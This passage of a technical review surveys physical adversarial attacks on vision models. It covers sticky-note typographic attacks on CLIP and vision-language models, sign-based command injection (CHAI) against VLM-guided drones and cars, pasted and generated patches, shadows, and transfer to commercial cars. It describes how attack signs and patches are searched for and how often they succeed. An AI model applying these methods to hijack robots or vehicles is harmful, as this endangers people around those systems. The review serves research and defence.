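| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The first three rows are CLIP-type models, which only compare images with texts. Handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 of these models. The drop was 36 points when Westerhoff and colleagues typed the same words into the images digitally. Accuracy fell further when the notes were larger. Large CLIP-type models were no safer than small ones.

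The last four rows are vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Many of them use a CLIP-type encoder to process images, and both LLaVA models use the second encoder in the table. The smaller LLaVA model does about as badly as that encoder alone, while the larger one answers most questions correctly. A better language model can apparently make up for much of the encoder's weakness, perhaps because the question asks what the image depicts and a stronger model is better at telling an object from a label.

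The encoder still matters, but how much is unclear. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that changing only the encoder components that carry word meaning substantially improved answers to questions about images with misleading text. However, in a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they replaced a model's encoder with one that had done better in their test.

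### Signs that give orders

GPT-4o almost ignored the sticky notes. It did much worse in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which tested signs placed in front of drones and cars that use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. A language model proposes about ten phrases for the sign. A search then tries combinations of phrase and colours on several images of the scene, gradually favouring those that produce the command the attacker wants. The attacker needs the model's outputs and its instructions, but not its weights.

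The researchers tested the signs on images that the search had not used. One drone had to pick a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to find a police car, and a driving system had to choose a manoeuvre based on street photographs. They also printed signs for a small robot car, which had to stop behind another vehicle in a corridor. The figures are the share of images for which the model produced the attacker's chosen output.

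| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, often makes these mistakes even with no sign present. In the driving task, the sign adds only about 18 points to its error rate. GPT-4o is more vulnerable, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition.

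GPT-4o's poor result here is compatible with its good one on the sticky notes. A driver is supposed to act on signs, whereas a word on a note is irrelevant to identifying the object in the picture. In one test, GPT-4o explained that the robot car could collide with something, but then cited the sign "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe to move. The driving signs also came from a search, while the sticky notes were not chosen to fool any particular model.

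Wording mattered more than appearance in most of these tests. In the police-car task, well-chosen words in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o 86.5% of the time, while poorly chosen words never did, whatever their colours. But in the drone-landing task, choosing the colours as well as the words raised success from 25.5% to 72.8%. A sign reading "Proceed" made the driving system go past pedestrians only after the researchers changed its colours. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), nobody fully understands why appearance has this effect. The words don't all have to be English, since "Turn izquierda" also made the driving system turn left.

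Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that fetches objects and keeps a map of its surroundings. They placed stickers with the name of the requested object around the home. When CLIP gave that name to the wrong item, the robot stored the label in its map and kept acting on it after the sticker had left its view. In some runs, it picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). The researchers selected those 59 from a set of 1,199 because the robot fails at most tasks even without an attack, and they kept only failures that they could clearly blame on the sticker. They had also modified the robot to make the test possible. Its original detector, DETIC, labels objects without CLIP, and they reason from its design that stickers would not affect it. The result therefore applies to robots that, like this modified one, let a CLIP-type model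 overrule their detector.

### Pasted objects and generated features

In a copy/paste attack, the attacker pastes one natural image into another to change the network's output to a class that neither image shows. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gave an early example. Its maps of a classifier's representations suggested that the classifier associated a baseball's red stitching with a great white shark's mouth. Pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale did change the output to "great white shark".

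Finding such pairs by eye is slow. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, get candidates from patches that they compute inside an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Instead of adjusting pixels, a feature-level attack adjusts numbers δ inside the generator G, and the generator draws the patch:

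minimise over δ: E[J(f(A(G(δ), x, l)), t)] + R(G(δ))

The new term R penalises patches that look unrealistic or that look like the target class. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the earlier patch formulas. Because the generator has learned to draw natural images, its patches tend to contain recognisable shapes and textures instead of coloured static. A person can guess which real object the patch resembles and test the guess by pasting in a photograph of that object.

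Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search for images to paste in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). They compute many feature-level patches for a target class and record the network's representations of them. They also record its representations of a large collection of natural images and rank these images by cosine similarity to the patches. The program then pastes the closest matches into photographs to test whether the predicted class changes. This test matters because a natural image can resemble a patch in the network's representation without having the same effect on the output. In an ImageNet classifier, the search found hundreds of weaknesses that a person can describe in words.

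Other attackers fix the content in advance and search only for where to put it. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses ordinary sun stickers and looks for the most damaging position. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses plain coloured rectangles as strokes. Its program tries 25 random strokes at a time, keeps the one that most reduces the network's confidence in the right class, and repeats this until the strokes cover about 1% or 2% of the image. It then replaces strokes one by one with better ones.

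At the 2% setting, with up to 10,000 rounds of queries per image, these strokes changed the output of ResNet-50 for 98.4% of images, VGG-16 for 100% and the transformer ViT-B/16 for 95.2%. Making the networks output a randomly chosen class was harder, with success rates of 43.0%, 80.0% and 70.8% respectively. The pattern on the strokes is trivial, so the attack's success must depend mostly on their placement, and the program finds a new placement for each image and each network. Gupta and colleagues do not assume that anyone could reproduce the strokes on a real object.

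### Light and shadow

An attacker who uses light does not have to touch the object. Fang and colleagues write that people easily overlook such an attack because it resembles natural lighting. The attacker has only a few properties to choose, such as the colour, angle, width and brightness of a laser pointer's beam, or the outline and darkness of a shadow. To cast the shadow, the attacker holds a piece of card of the right shape between the sun and the target.

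Zhong, Liu and colleagues tested shadows on traffic signs in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022). They simulated a shadow by darkening a polygon on the sign, then moved the polygon's corners until the classifier gave a wrong answer, using only the classifier's outputs to guide the search. The attack succeeded on 98.23% of test images from LISA and 90.47% from GTSRB, the two sign collections that Eykholt and colleagues had used. With real shadows, it misled the classifier on images from a moving camera more than 95% of the time.

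These attacks are only untargeted. A real shadow also moves with the sun and disappears under cloud, which limits an attacker who cannot be at the sign at the right moment. The search fits each shadow to a particular sign and classifier, so the high success rates are not evidence that the attacks transfer between models.

### What counts as success without a limit

Stickers, shadows and signs can change an image by more than any norm bound would allow. Researchers therefore need another way to decide whether the network is wrong. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use human judgement. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x for which

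f(x) ≠ o(x)

where f(x) is the network's output and o(x) is the label that people give the image. No original image has to exist. Song and colleagues had a generator draw new images of a chosen class, searched for ones that the classifier put in another class, and asked crowd workers whether the images still showed the intended one. Their images got past defences with a mathematical guarantee against small changes, which is unsurprising because the guarantee does not cover an image made from scratch.

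With this definition, the difficulty lies in determining o(x), because people can disagree about an image and an attacker could exploit this by submitting ambiguous ones. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a public contest that deals with this by limiting the task to telling birds from bicycles and accepting only images on which all the human judges agree. This is practical for two very different classes, but would be much harder for ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are breeds of dog.

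The result can also depend on the question the judges are asked. People asked which object they see would all agree that the apple with the note is an apple, but CLIP only measures how well a text fits an image, and "iPod" does fit an image containing that word. The network may represent both the apple and the label, but the forced choice of one class hides this. Some of the signs in *CHAI*, by contrast, might fool people too. For example, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car might persuade a human officer. If they did, the attack would be an ordinary disguise, and the model's answer would not be an adversarial error.

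Success rates are also harder to compare when the attacker may submit any image. A norm-bounded attack starts from a fixed set of test images, so the number of attempts is clear. But even an excellent classifier gets some ordinary photographs wrong, so an attacker with a free choice of images can discard thousands of failures and report the rest. The success rate then depends on how the researchers define an attempt and how long they search.

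### Does shared training data make these attacks transfer?

The sticky notes give the broadest evidence that an attack can work on many models without access to any of them. They work on many CLIP-type models but mostly fail on GPT-4o. About 66% succeed on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14-336, about 19% on the SigLIP model and about 3% on GPT-4o. The notes have no transfer rate in the strict sense, because nobody computed them on a surrogate, but treating the OpenAI CLIP model as the surrogate gives a rate of 0.28 for SigLIP and 0.05 for GPT-4o.

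Training data explains some of the variation. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same architecture, ViT-B-16, trained on different collections of captioned images. Accuracy on the written notes ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The model trained on the unfiltered collection CommonPool scored 88.7%, while the one trained on a version filtered to keep only images that OpenAI's CLIP scored as similar to their captions reached 71.2%. A plausible reason is that a network that responds to written words gives high similarity scores to pictures containing their own captions, so filtering with it increases their share of the training set. The weakness can then pass from one model to another through the data, without any sharing of weights.

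Dataset size confounds this comparison. The models that did best were trained on smaller collections than the worst one, and may have learned to read text less well. Between two versions of another collection, DataComp, training on the larger gave 68.4% and training on the smaller gave 80.1%. Susceptibility may therefore depend as much on how well a model recognises text as on which associations its training data contain.

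By contrast, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues report in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* that curating the training data has minimal effect. They attack with logos and other graphics common in web images, and with text taken from them, and report that these attacks work across diverse models. The two findings are compatible if an attacker can find an effective graphic for almost any model, while a fixed set of words works on only some. In that case, shared web data would give many models the same kind of weakness, but a particular attack might not transfer between them.

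Several impressive results do not measure transfer between models. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues report "transferability" above 70%, but they mean success on new images of similar scenes, which is universality. Signs made for a single drone image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image and 48.4% on others, while signs made for several images at once succeeded 72.8% of the time on those images and 71.4% on others. The signs were optimised separately for GPT-4o and InternVL, so these results do not show how signs made for one model would do on the other.

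There is less evidence that attacks with pasted objects transfer between models. The automated search's hundreds of successes were against the same classifier that had supplied the candidates. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues demonstrated feature-level attacks on networks whose weights they had not used, so some transfer is possible. ImageNet classifiers could plausibly share associations, such as the one between baseballs and sharks, because they learn from the same photographs, but an association can also come from the architecture or from chance during training.

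To show that meaningful content makes an attack transfer better, researchers would have to compare the attack with a computed patch of the same size, in the same scenes and on the same victim models. The sticky notes would suit this comparison well because the blank notes already control for occlusion.

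## How often patches work on networks they were not made for

Researchers have tested computed patches on other networks many times since 2017, and some of the published figures are high. Many of these figures include not only real transfer but also errors that any object covering part of the picture would have caused. Suppose an attacker computes a patch on a surrogate network, then tests it on the surrogate and the victim with 100 images that both get right without the patch. The surrogate gets 90 wrong and the victim gets 18 wrong, so the transfer rate is 18/90, or 0.2. If a plain grey square of the same size, in the same places, makes the victim get 10 wrong, the pattern on the patch accounts for only 8 percentage points of the victim's 18% error rate.

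The surrogate's result needs the same correction. If the grey square causes 10 errors there as well, the pattern adds 80 points on the surrogate and 8 on the victim, so only a tenth of its effect transfers. Even those 8 points may be due to chance, because if the two results come from separate sets of 100 images, the difference between 18 and 10 has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Researchers get a more precise estimate by putting both patches on the same images and comparing the results image by image.

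### How transfer figures get inflated

Untargeted attacks succeed more easily than targeted ones because any wrong label counts. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, and almost any obstruction will cause some errors. Brown and colleagues mention an attack that fooled a classifier on most images by changing one pixel out of 1,024. The attacker accepted any wrong label and worked on one image at a time. A patch has to be much larger to produce "toaster" in any scene on an unfamiliar network.

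The success rate of an attack on a detector also depends on what is counted as a success. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) fixed flat screens to a parked car and changed the patches on them to suit the camera's angle. They counted every video frame in which YOLOv2 did not report a car, even if it reported a bus or a truck instead. Counted this way, their best patches succeeded in 80% of frames over a quarter-circle of camera positions. Because calling a car a truck would make little difference to a self-driving system, they also computed patches to suppress all three labels. The best of these succeeded in 72% of frames.

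A large patch causes errors just by covering things. Wu and colleagues tested this on R50-FPN, a version of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. A grey patch on each person's body reduced the detector's average precision from 82.2 to 50. In another test, a patch computed to hide horses reduced average precision for horses from 84.5 to 27.9, but a plain grey patch reduced it further, to 22.7.

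However, grey may not be a neutral control. On R50-FPN, a patch of random noise left average precision at 59.8, almost 10 points higher than with the grey patch. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, found that all 28 of their detectors seemed sensitive to one shade, mid-grey. They suspect this is a side effect of training, which often uses that shade to fill empty parts of an image. A careful test would therefore include several plain patches, because the pattern's apparent contribution depends on which plain patch is the baseline.

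Similarity between the surrogate and the victim can inflate a result further. Wu and colleagues trained a patch against YOLOv2 that reduced the detector's average precision to 10.7, and that of a copy they had retrained from scratch to 7.5. This counts as transfer because the copy has different weights, but it shares the original's architecture and training images, which few attackers would know.

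Some figures for "transferability" don't involve a second network. The 71% that Hoory and colleagues report is the success rate of patches made for a Hyundai and placed on a Fiat, with YOLOv2 as the detector for both cars. The rate was 51% on a Toyota of a different colour.

### The record from classifiers to detectors

The table below lists the main measurements in order. Its later rows come from three more papers. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove commercial cars past altered signs (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested patches on simulated billboards (*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Yan, Hu and colleagues tried to hide pedestrians (*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, 2026). The measures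 differ too much for the results to be ranked against each other.

| Study | Surrogate | Victim | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Four ImageNet classifiers | A fifth | Images labelled "toaster" | Well above a photograph of a toaster; rates only as curves |
| Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | R50-FPN | Average precision: clean, grey, computed patch | 82.2, 50, 21.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Same | 81.6, 65.6, 18.1 |
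| Wu and colleagues | R50-C4 | YOLOv3 | Same | 81.6, 65.6, 57.6 |
| Hoory and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Frames with no car reported | 10.5% to 13.8% |
| Hoory and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Fast R-CNN, Mask R-CNN | Same | No transfer |
| Bayer and colleagues | Each of 28 detectors | The other 27 | Fall in mean average precision | Largest for patches from big YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | Four commercial cars | Test combinations in which the car missed the sign | 2 of 30 |
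| Fernandez and colleagues | Each of three driving models | The other two | Frames with the attacker's unsafe command | 58.3% to 74.3% |
| Yan and colleagues | Each of eight detectors | The other seven | Mean average precision, with clean images set at 100% | Below 45% |

Brown and colleagues' test was hard because the patch had to make the victim output one chosen class, but easier because the classifiers were similar. All five were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and two of them, VGG16 and VGG19, differ mainly in the number of layers. A patch computed with one of these two among the surrogates is more likely to work on the other.

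They also tested a printed patch on another company's phone app. This test was more realistic because they had not designed the patch for the app. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture, more than it had needed in their banana photograph. They give no success rate for this test.

Wu and colleagues' results show how much the control can change a conclusion. Compared with clean images, their YOLOv2 patch lowered average precision by 52.9 points on YOLOv2 and 60.7 points on R50-FPN. The ratio of the second loss to the first is 1.15, as though the patch worked better on the victim than on the surrogate. Compared with the grey patch, the losses are 37.3 and 28.5 points and the ratio is 0.76, which is still substantial transfer between two quite different kinds of detector. A patch computed on R50-FPN was slightly less effective against that detector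 than the YOLOv2 patch.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker, so good transfer from one detector to another does not guarantee good transfer the other way. A patch made on R50-C4, another version of Faster R-CNN, lowered YOLOv3's score by only 8 points more than a plain grey patch did, compared with 21.4 points on R50-C4 itself.

Much of this digital transfer disappeared in print. R50-FPN, which the pasted YOLOv2 patch had degraded so much, was the most robust detector in the poster tests, with only a slight loss. FCOS, a detector of a different design that Wu and colleagues had never used as a surrogate, was the most vulnerable to posters. Plain posters did not fool it, so the pattern mattered. But FCOS resisted the printed sweatshirts quite well. The sweatshirts that hid their wearers from YOLOv2 about half the time did not transfer well to other detectors.

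Hoory and colleagues' screens were also much less successful on networks other than the surrogate. They computed patches with three different losses. One patch reached 80% on YOLOv2, the surrogate, but succeeded in only 11.7% of frames on YOLOv3, a transfer rate of 0.15. Another did slightly better on YOLOv3, at 13.8%, even though it had reached only 41.3% on YOLOv2.

The attack on YOLOv3 worked very well from behind the car but poorly from the side, a difference the averages don't show. Hoory and colleagues give no error rate for blank screens, so the detectors may have missed the car in some frames only because the screens covered part of it. All the detectors were trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so shared training data was not enough to make the patches work on the two R-CNN detectors.

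Bayer and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with 280 patches, ten made on each of 28 detectors. They put every patch at the same position and scale on people in test images and measured how far mean average precision fell. Patches made on larger detectors usually transferred better than those made on smaller detectors of the same design. Patches made on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest versions of YOLOv8 transferred poorly.

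Every detector in this comparison except RT-DETR belongs to the YOLO family, so the study is strong evidence about transfer within that family and weaker evidence about transfer elsewhere. Patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 also had less effect on RT-DETR, which suggests that patches transfer less well outside the family. YOLO-NAS patches may have transferred poorly partly because they were weak, since patches from most of the other designs damaged YOLO-NAS more than its own did.

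### Commercial cars

Wang and colleagues looked for published attacks with the best chance of working on a real car. They chose three that had already hidden printed signs from a network they were not made for: a version for detectors of RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and SIB and FTE, from later papers. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. In white-box tests, the rebuilt attacks matched or exceeded the original success rates, except that RP2 fell 3 points short.

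The researchers computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and a recent Faster R-CNN, and printed the results as stickers for stop signs and 25 mph signs. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They tested on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, giving five pairs of car and sign. They tried six attacks on each pair and drove each of the 30 combinations three times.

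The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. With the stickers on, two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on their second networks. Both successes were with the stop sign and on the same car, one using RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB computed on YOLOv5. Neither attack worked on that car with the speed limit sign. FTE, whose inventors had reported success against a commercial car of an unnamed model, failed on all four cars.

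With only three runs per combination, one failed combination tells us little, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The 28 failures together are much more persuasive, though they are not independent, because they involve only four cars. Wang and colleagues explain that even three runs took over two hours per car. Thirty would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

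For the two successes, Wang and colleagues tested clean signs but not signs with plain stickers, so the results do not show whether the car missed the stop sign because of the stickers' pattern or because they covered part of the sign. Four other sticker attacks on the same sign failed in that car, which makes covering alone a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the stickers differed in shape and position. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why this car was so easy to fool, but Wang and colleagues suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may be using an older model.

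### When a car remembers the sign

A car can display a sign even after its network has stopped detecting it. Wang and colleagues held a sign in front of each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. They had stored its type and location, and cleared this memory only when they passed the spot. Ordinary object tracking, by comparison, keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

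This memory makes hiding attacks much harder, because one lapse during the approach is enough for the car to store the sign. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign, and an attack fools the network in each stretch with probability f. If the stretches are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability f^m

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m

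If an attack succeeds in half of individual frames (f = 0.5), then over five frames (m = 5) a hiding attack works 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Most earlier papers averaged success over all frames, which would give both attacks 50%.

Wang and colleagues' full formula lets f vary with distance, because many patches work well from far away and badly close up, or the reverse. They applied it to printed stop signs up to 30 metres away, assuming ordinary speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The six other detectors in the table below include two built on transformers and several versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

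| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, with memory | Six other detectors, per frame | Six other detectors, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On the six other detectors, the average falls from 39.1% to 12.6% when the formula includes memory. Transfer between networks can therefore be moderate even when the attack on the car nearly always fails. The failed tests on the three cars with a memory show that the stickers did not fool the network for long enough, but we cannot infer from them how often the stickers fooled it.

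The slow driving made the task harder still. The number of stretches m is the detection distance divided by the distance the car covers while memorising a sign, so m is six times as large at 5 mph as at 30 mph. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and the attack has to work the whole time. But the formula may exaggerate the effect of memory. If a patch fails because of poor light or a bad print, it will tend to fail in every stretch, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a success rate.

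Memory cannot explain every failure, because the fourth car had no memory and all six attacks failed on it too. The patches may not have transferred to its network. The scoring rule leaves some doubt, though, because an attack succeeded only if the car did not show the stop sign before passing it. A brief detection during the long, slow approach might have been enough for the attack to count as a failure.

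The car tests covered only hiding attacks, so the 6.67% does not apply to attacks that make a car report a sign that isn't there. With memory included, the appearing version of SIB reached an estimated 64.2% on the six other detectors, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version. The study did not show that a commercial car would react that way, but the estimate is a reason not to take the stickers' failure as evidence that cars are protected against attacks in general.

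### Recent claims of strong transfer

Yan and colleagues report that their patches for hiding pedestrians transfer well between detectors. Their method attacks a detector's confidence scores, the positions of its boxes and the step that removes overlapping boxes, all at the same time. They computed patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. They treated whatever a detector found in clean images as correct, so its score without a patch was 100%. With a patch, the score fell below 45% for every combination of detectors.

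Seven of the eight detectors are versions of YOLO. Only the eighth, Faster R-CNN, has a really different design, so the variety is similar to that in Bayer and colleagues' study. The column headings in the results table and the accompanying text disagree about which detector is the surrogate and which is the victim. The overall range is still safe to use, but readers can't tell from the table whether patches transfer better from YOLO to Faster R-CNN or from Faster R-CNN to YOLO.

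Yan and colleagues report no plain-patch control, but Bayer and colleagues tested patches of random noise on the same two image collections, INRIA and COCO. These patches did almost no damage on INRIA, where most of the pictures are simple scenes with pedestrians, and considerably more on COCO. Covering part of the picture is therefore unlikely, on its own, to explain the large losses Yan and colleagues found on INRIA, provided the patches were of similar size, but it may account for a good part of those on COCO. The printed patches were tested only from half a metre to one and a half metres away, much closer than most surveillance cameras get.

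*CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports "favorable" transfer of palmprint recognition attacks between models and between collections of palm images. The attacker computes one patch with full access to a recognition model and wears it on the palm during a scan. The models include general-purpose image networks and networks designed for palmprints, so their architectures differ more than those of the YOLO versions. But every model receives a grey image that standard software has already cropped and aligned, which removes much of the variation that a patch would meet in a street scene.

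Liu and colleagues chose a cross-shaped patch because, for the same number of pixels, it interrupts more of the long lines that identify a palm. A blank cross would interrupt them too, so the occlusion control is especially important here. The attacker's aim also matters, since an impostor needs a targeted attack. Most of the experiments were digital, with simulated printing and scanning, but there were some physical tests.

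The highest transfer rates come from Fernandez and colleagues, who tested three vision-language models for driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In another, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning towards a concrete barrier. The attacker sent each surrogate about 6,000 queries and adjusted the patch based on its answers, without using its weights. The table gives the share of frames with the unsafe recommendation at the crossing. The transfer rates in brackets are recalculated from those shares.

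| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% (0.77) | 62.1% (0.82) |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% (0.73) | 84.4% | 68.5% (0.81) |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% (0.91) | 72.1% (1.01) | 71.7% |

One of these rates, 1.01 for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, differs from the published 0.85. Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate in the usual way, which here gives 72.1 ÷ 71.7, but 0.85 is the result of dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead. Their highway results contain the same error.

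After the correction, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming transfer rate of the three models, at 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD. The paper argues that similar image encoders are the main reason for transfer, and that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it from patches made for the other two models. The corrected figures do not support the second claim.

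The three models also have similar image encoders, although they combine images and language in different ways. Fernandez and colleagues describe the encoders of Dolphins and LeapVAD as based on CLIP, and OmniDrive's as EVA-CLIP, a close relative. The high transfer rates are therefore good evidence that a different language model or a different way of connecting the parts gives little protection, but much weaker evidence that patches would transfer to a victim model with an unrelated image encoder.

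The patches did not cover the pedestrian or the barrier, so occlusion is less of a worry than the possibility that the models would have given unsafe advice without any attack. Fernandez and colleagues ran five trials per model and scenario with no patch, but their transfer tables do not subtract the errors from those trials. This could matter a great deal, since InternVL often chose the wrong manoeuvre in the street-sign tests even with no misleading sign present. An ordinary advertisement in the patch's position would have been a useful second control. Each table cell rests on five simulated drives of 8 to 12 sampled frames, and frames from the same drive resemble each other, so differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

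## Why a patch fits one network, and methods that widen its reach

Patches often work on networks related to the surrogate but lose most of their effect on others. There are three main explanations. A patch may exploit features that the victim model does not use. It may overfit the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. Or it may disturb the surrogate too narrowly, by changing a few internal features a lot, whereas invisible noise changes many. Each explanation suggests a way to make patches transfer better, and trying that method also tests the explanation.

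### Features that differ between networks

Some features help a network predict the right class but are easily upset. Suppose a classifier has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and F is a feature computed from the image x. The feature is useful if F tends to have the same sign as y. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

E[min over δ of y·F(x + δ)] ≥ γ

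Here γ is a threshold above zero. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, which do predict the class in ordinary photographs. One reply held that some adversarial examples are instead bugs of a single network and do not transfer. Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, write that non-robust features vary between networks while robust ones tend to be shared, which would explain why many attacks fail to transfer. But Ilyas and colleagues used non-robust features to explain why attacks succeed on other networks, since networks trained on similar data may learn some of the same ones. The theory can therefore fit either result unless someone measures which features two networks share.

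If non-robust features are the obstacle, an attacker should do better with a surrogate that ignores them. Adversarial training aims to produce such a network by choosing weights θ that keep the error L low even after the worst small change:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

The attacker then computes the patch on this network in the usual way. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, tested this as part of a comparison of 26 ImageNet classifiers, grouped into families by architecture and training. They placed patches 70 to 90 pixels wide towards the side of the image, to avoid covering the main object, and counted how often the victim output the target class.

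Patches computed with Brown and colleagues' method on two adversarially trained networks succeeded on ordinary networks 16.7% of the time, averaged over six families. Patches computed on ordinary surrogates averaged between 0.6% and 15.5%, depending on the surrogate's family, even though those averages include victims from the same family.

Patches transferred poorly in the opposite direction. Those computed on ordinary networks with the optimal-transport method described below made adversarially trained networks output the target class at most 5.1% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same asymmetry with invisible changes. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) also found that patches computed on ordinary networks reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained ones but almost never made them output the target class.

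The theory predicts this asymmetry if adversarially trained networks respond mainly to robust features and ordinary networks respond to both robust and non-robust features. But the gain was uneven. Patches from the adversarially trained surrogates succeeded 43.1% of the time on older convolutional networks, 5.2% on Swin, a family of transformers, and 3.4% on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. Either these newer networks do not share the same robust features, or a patch cannot easily exploit those features.

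Printed patches raise another problem for this explanation. The attacker computes them by averaging over changes in angle, size and lighting, so a pattern that depends on fragile details should not survive. Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts worked on YOLOv2 despite distortion from the fabric and the camera, but they transferred poorly, so a pattern can evidently withstand disturbance without fooling other networks.

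Wang, Chou and colleagues tried to extract robust features directly. They adjust a list of numbers z, from which a decoder D draws an image, until N surrogates M₁ to M_N all recognise the target class t despite added noise δ:

minimise over z: (1/N) Σᵢ L(Mᵢ(D(z) + δ), t)

The attack then blends these features into a photograph and removes unnecessary changes. With ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates, it produced the target class on nine other networks 56% of the time on average. Of four earlier attacks computed on the same surrogates, the best reached 40%, and the two that used patches reached 15% and 21%.

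This method can change any part of the image, so these figures do not show how a patch made of robust features would perform. Some of the nine victims are also close relatives of the surrogates. The attack succeeded 96% of the time on VGG-19 but only 18% on a vision transformer.

### Overfitting the surrogate

An attacker often computes a patch on a single network. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values to adjust, and nothing in the objective penalises a pattern that works only with that network's weights. Using more photographs does not add such a penalty, because they all pass through the same weights.

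Labarbarie and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting by replacing only the last part of a network. They kept the encoder of Swin-T, the layers that turn an image into a representation, and trained a new, equally accurate classifier on top of it. Patches computed to raise the target class's score lost nearly half their success, while patches computed on the encoder's representation lost almost none. The score-based patches had apparently fitted details of the old classifier that the new one did not share.

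An earlier experiment by the same team changed the encoder too. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) further trained Darknet-19, an image classifier, as part of the detector YOLOv2. They saved a copy every 300 steps and tested each one with a patch computed on the original. The patch's effect on the network's features shrank quickly, and after 600 steps the features it disturbed most had changed noticeably. They could still compute a new patch for each copy, so the extra training had not made the network resistant to patches in general.

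However, different weights alone do not always defeat a patch. Wu and colleagues' patch for YOLOv2 worked even better on a copy of the detector that they had retrained from scratch. Their patch differed from the Darknet patch in several ways. They designed it to lower a detector's objectness scores and placed it on people of various sizes, while the Darknet patch stayed in one corner and was designed only to disturb the last layer's features.

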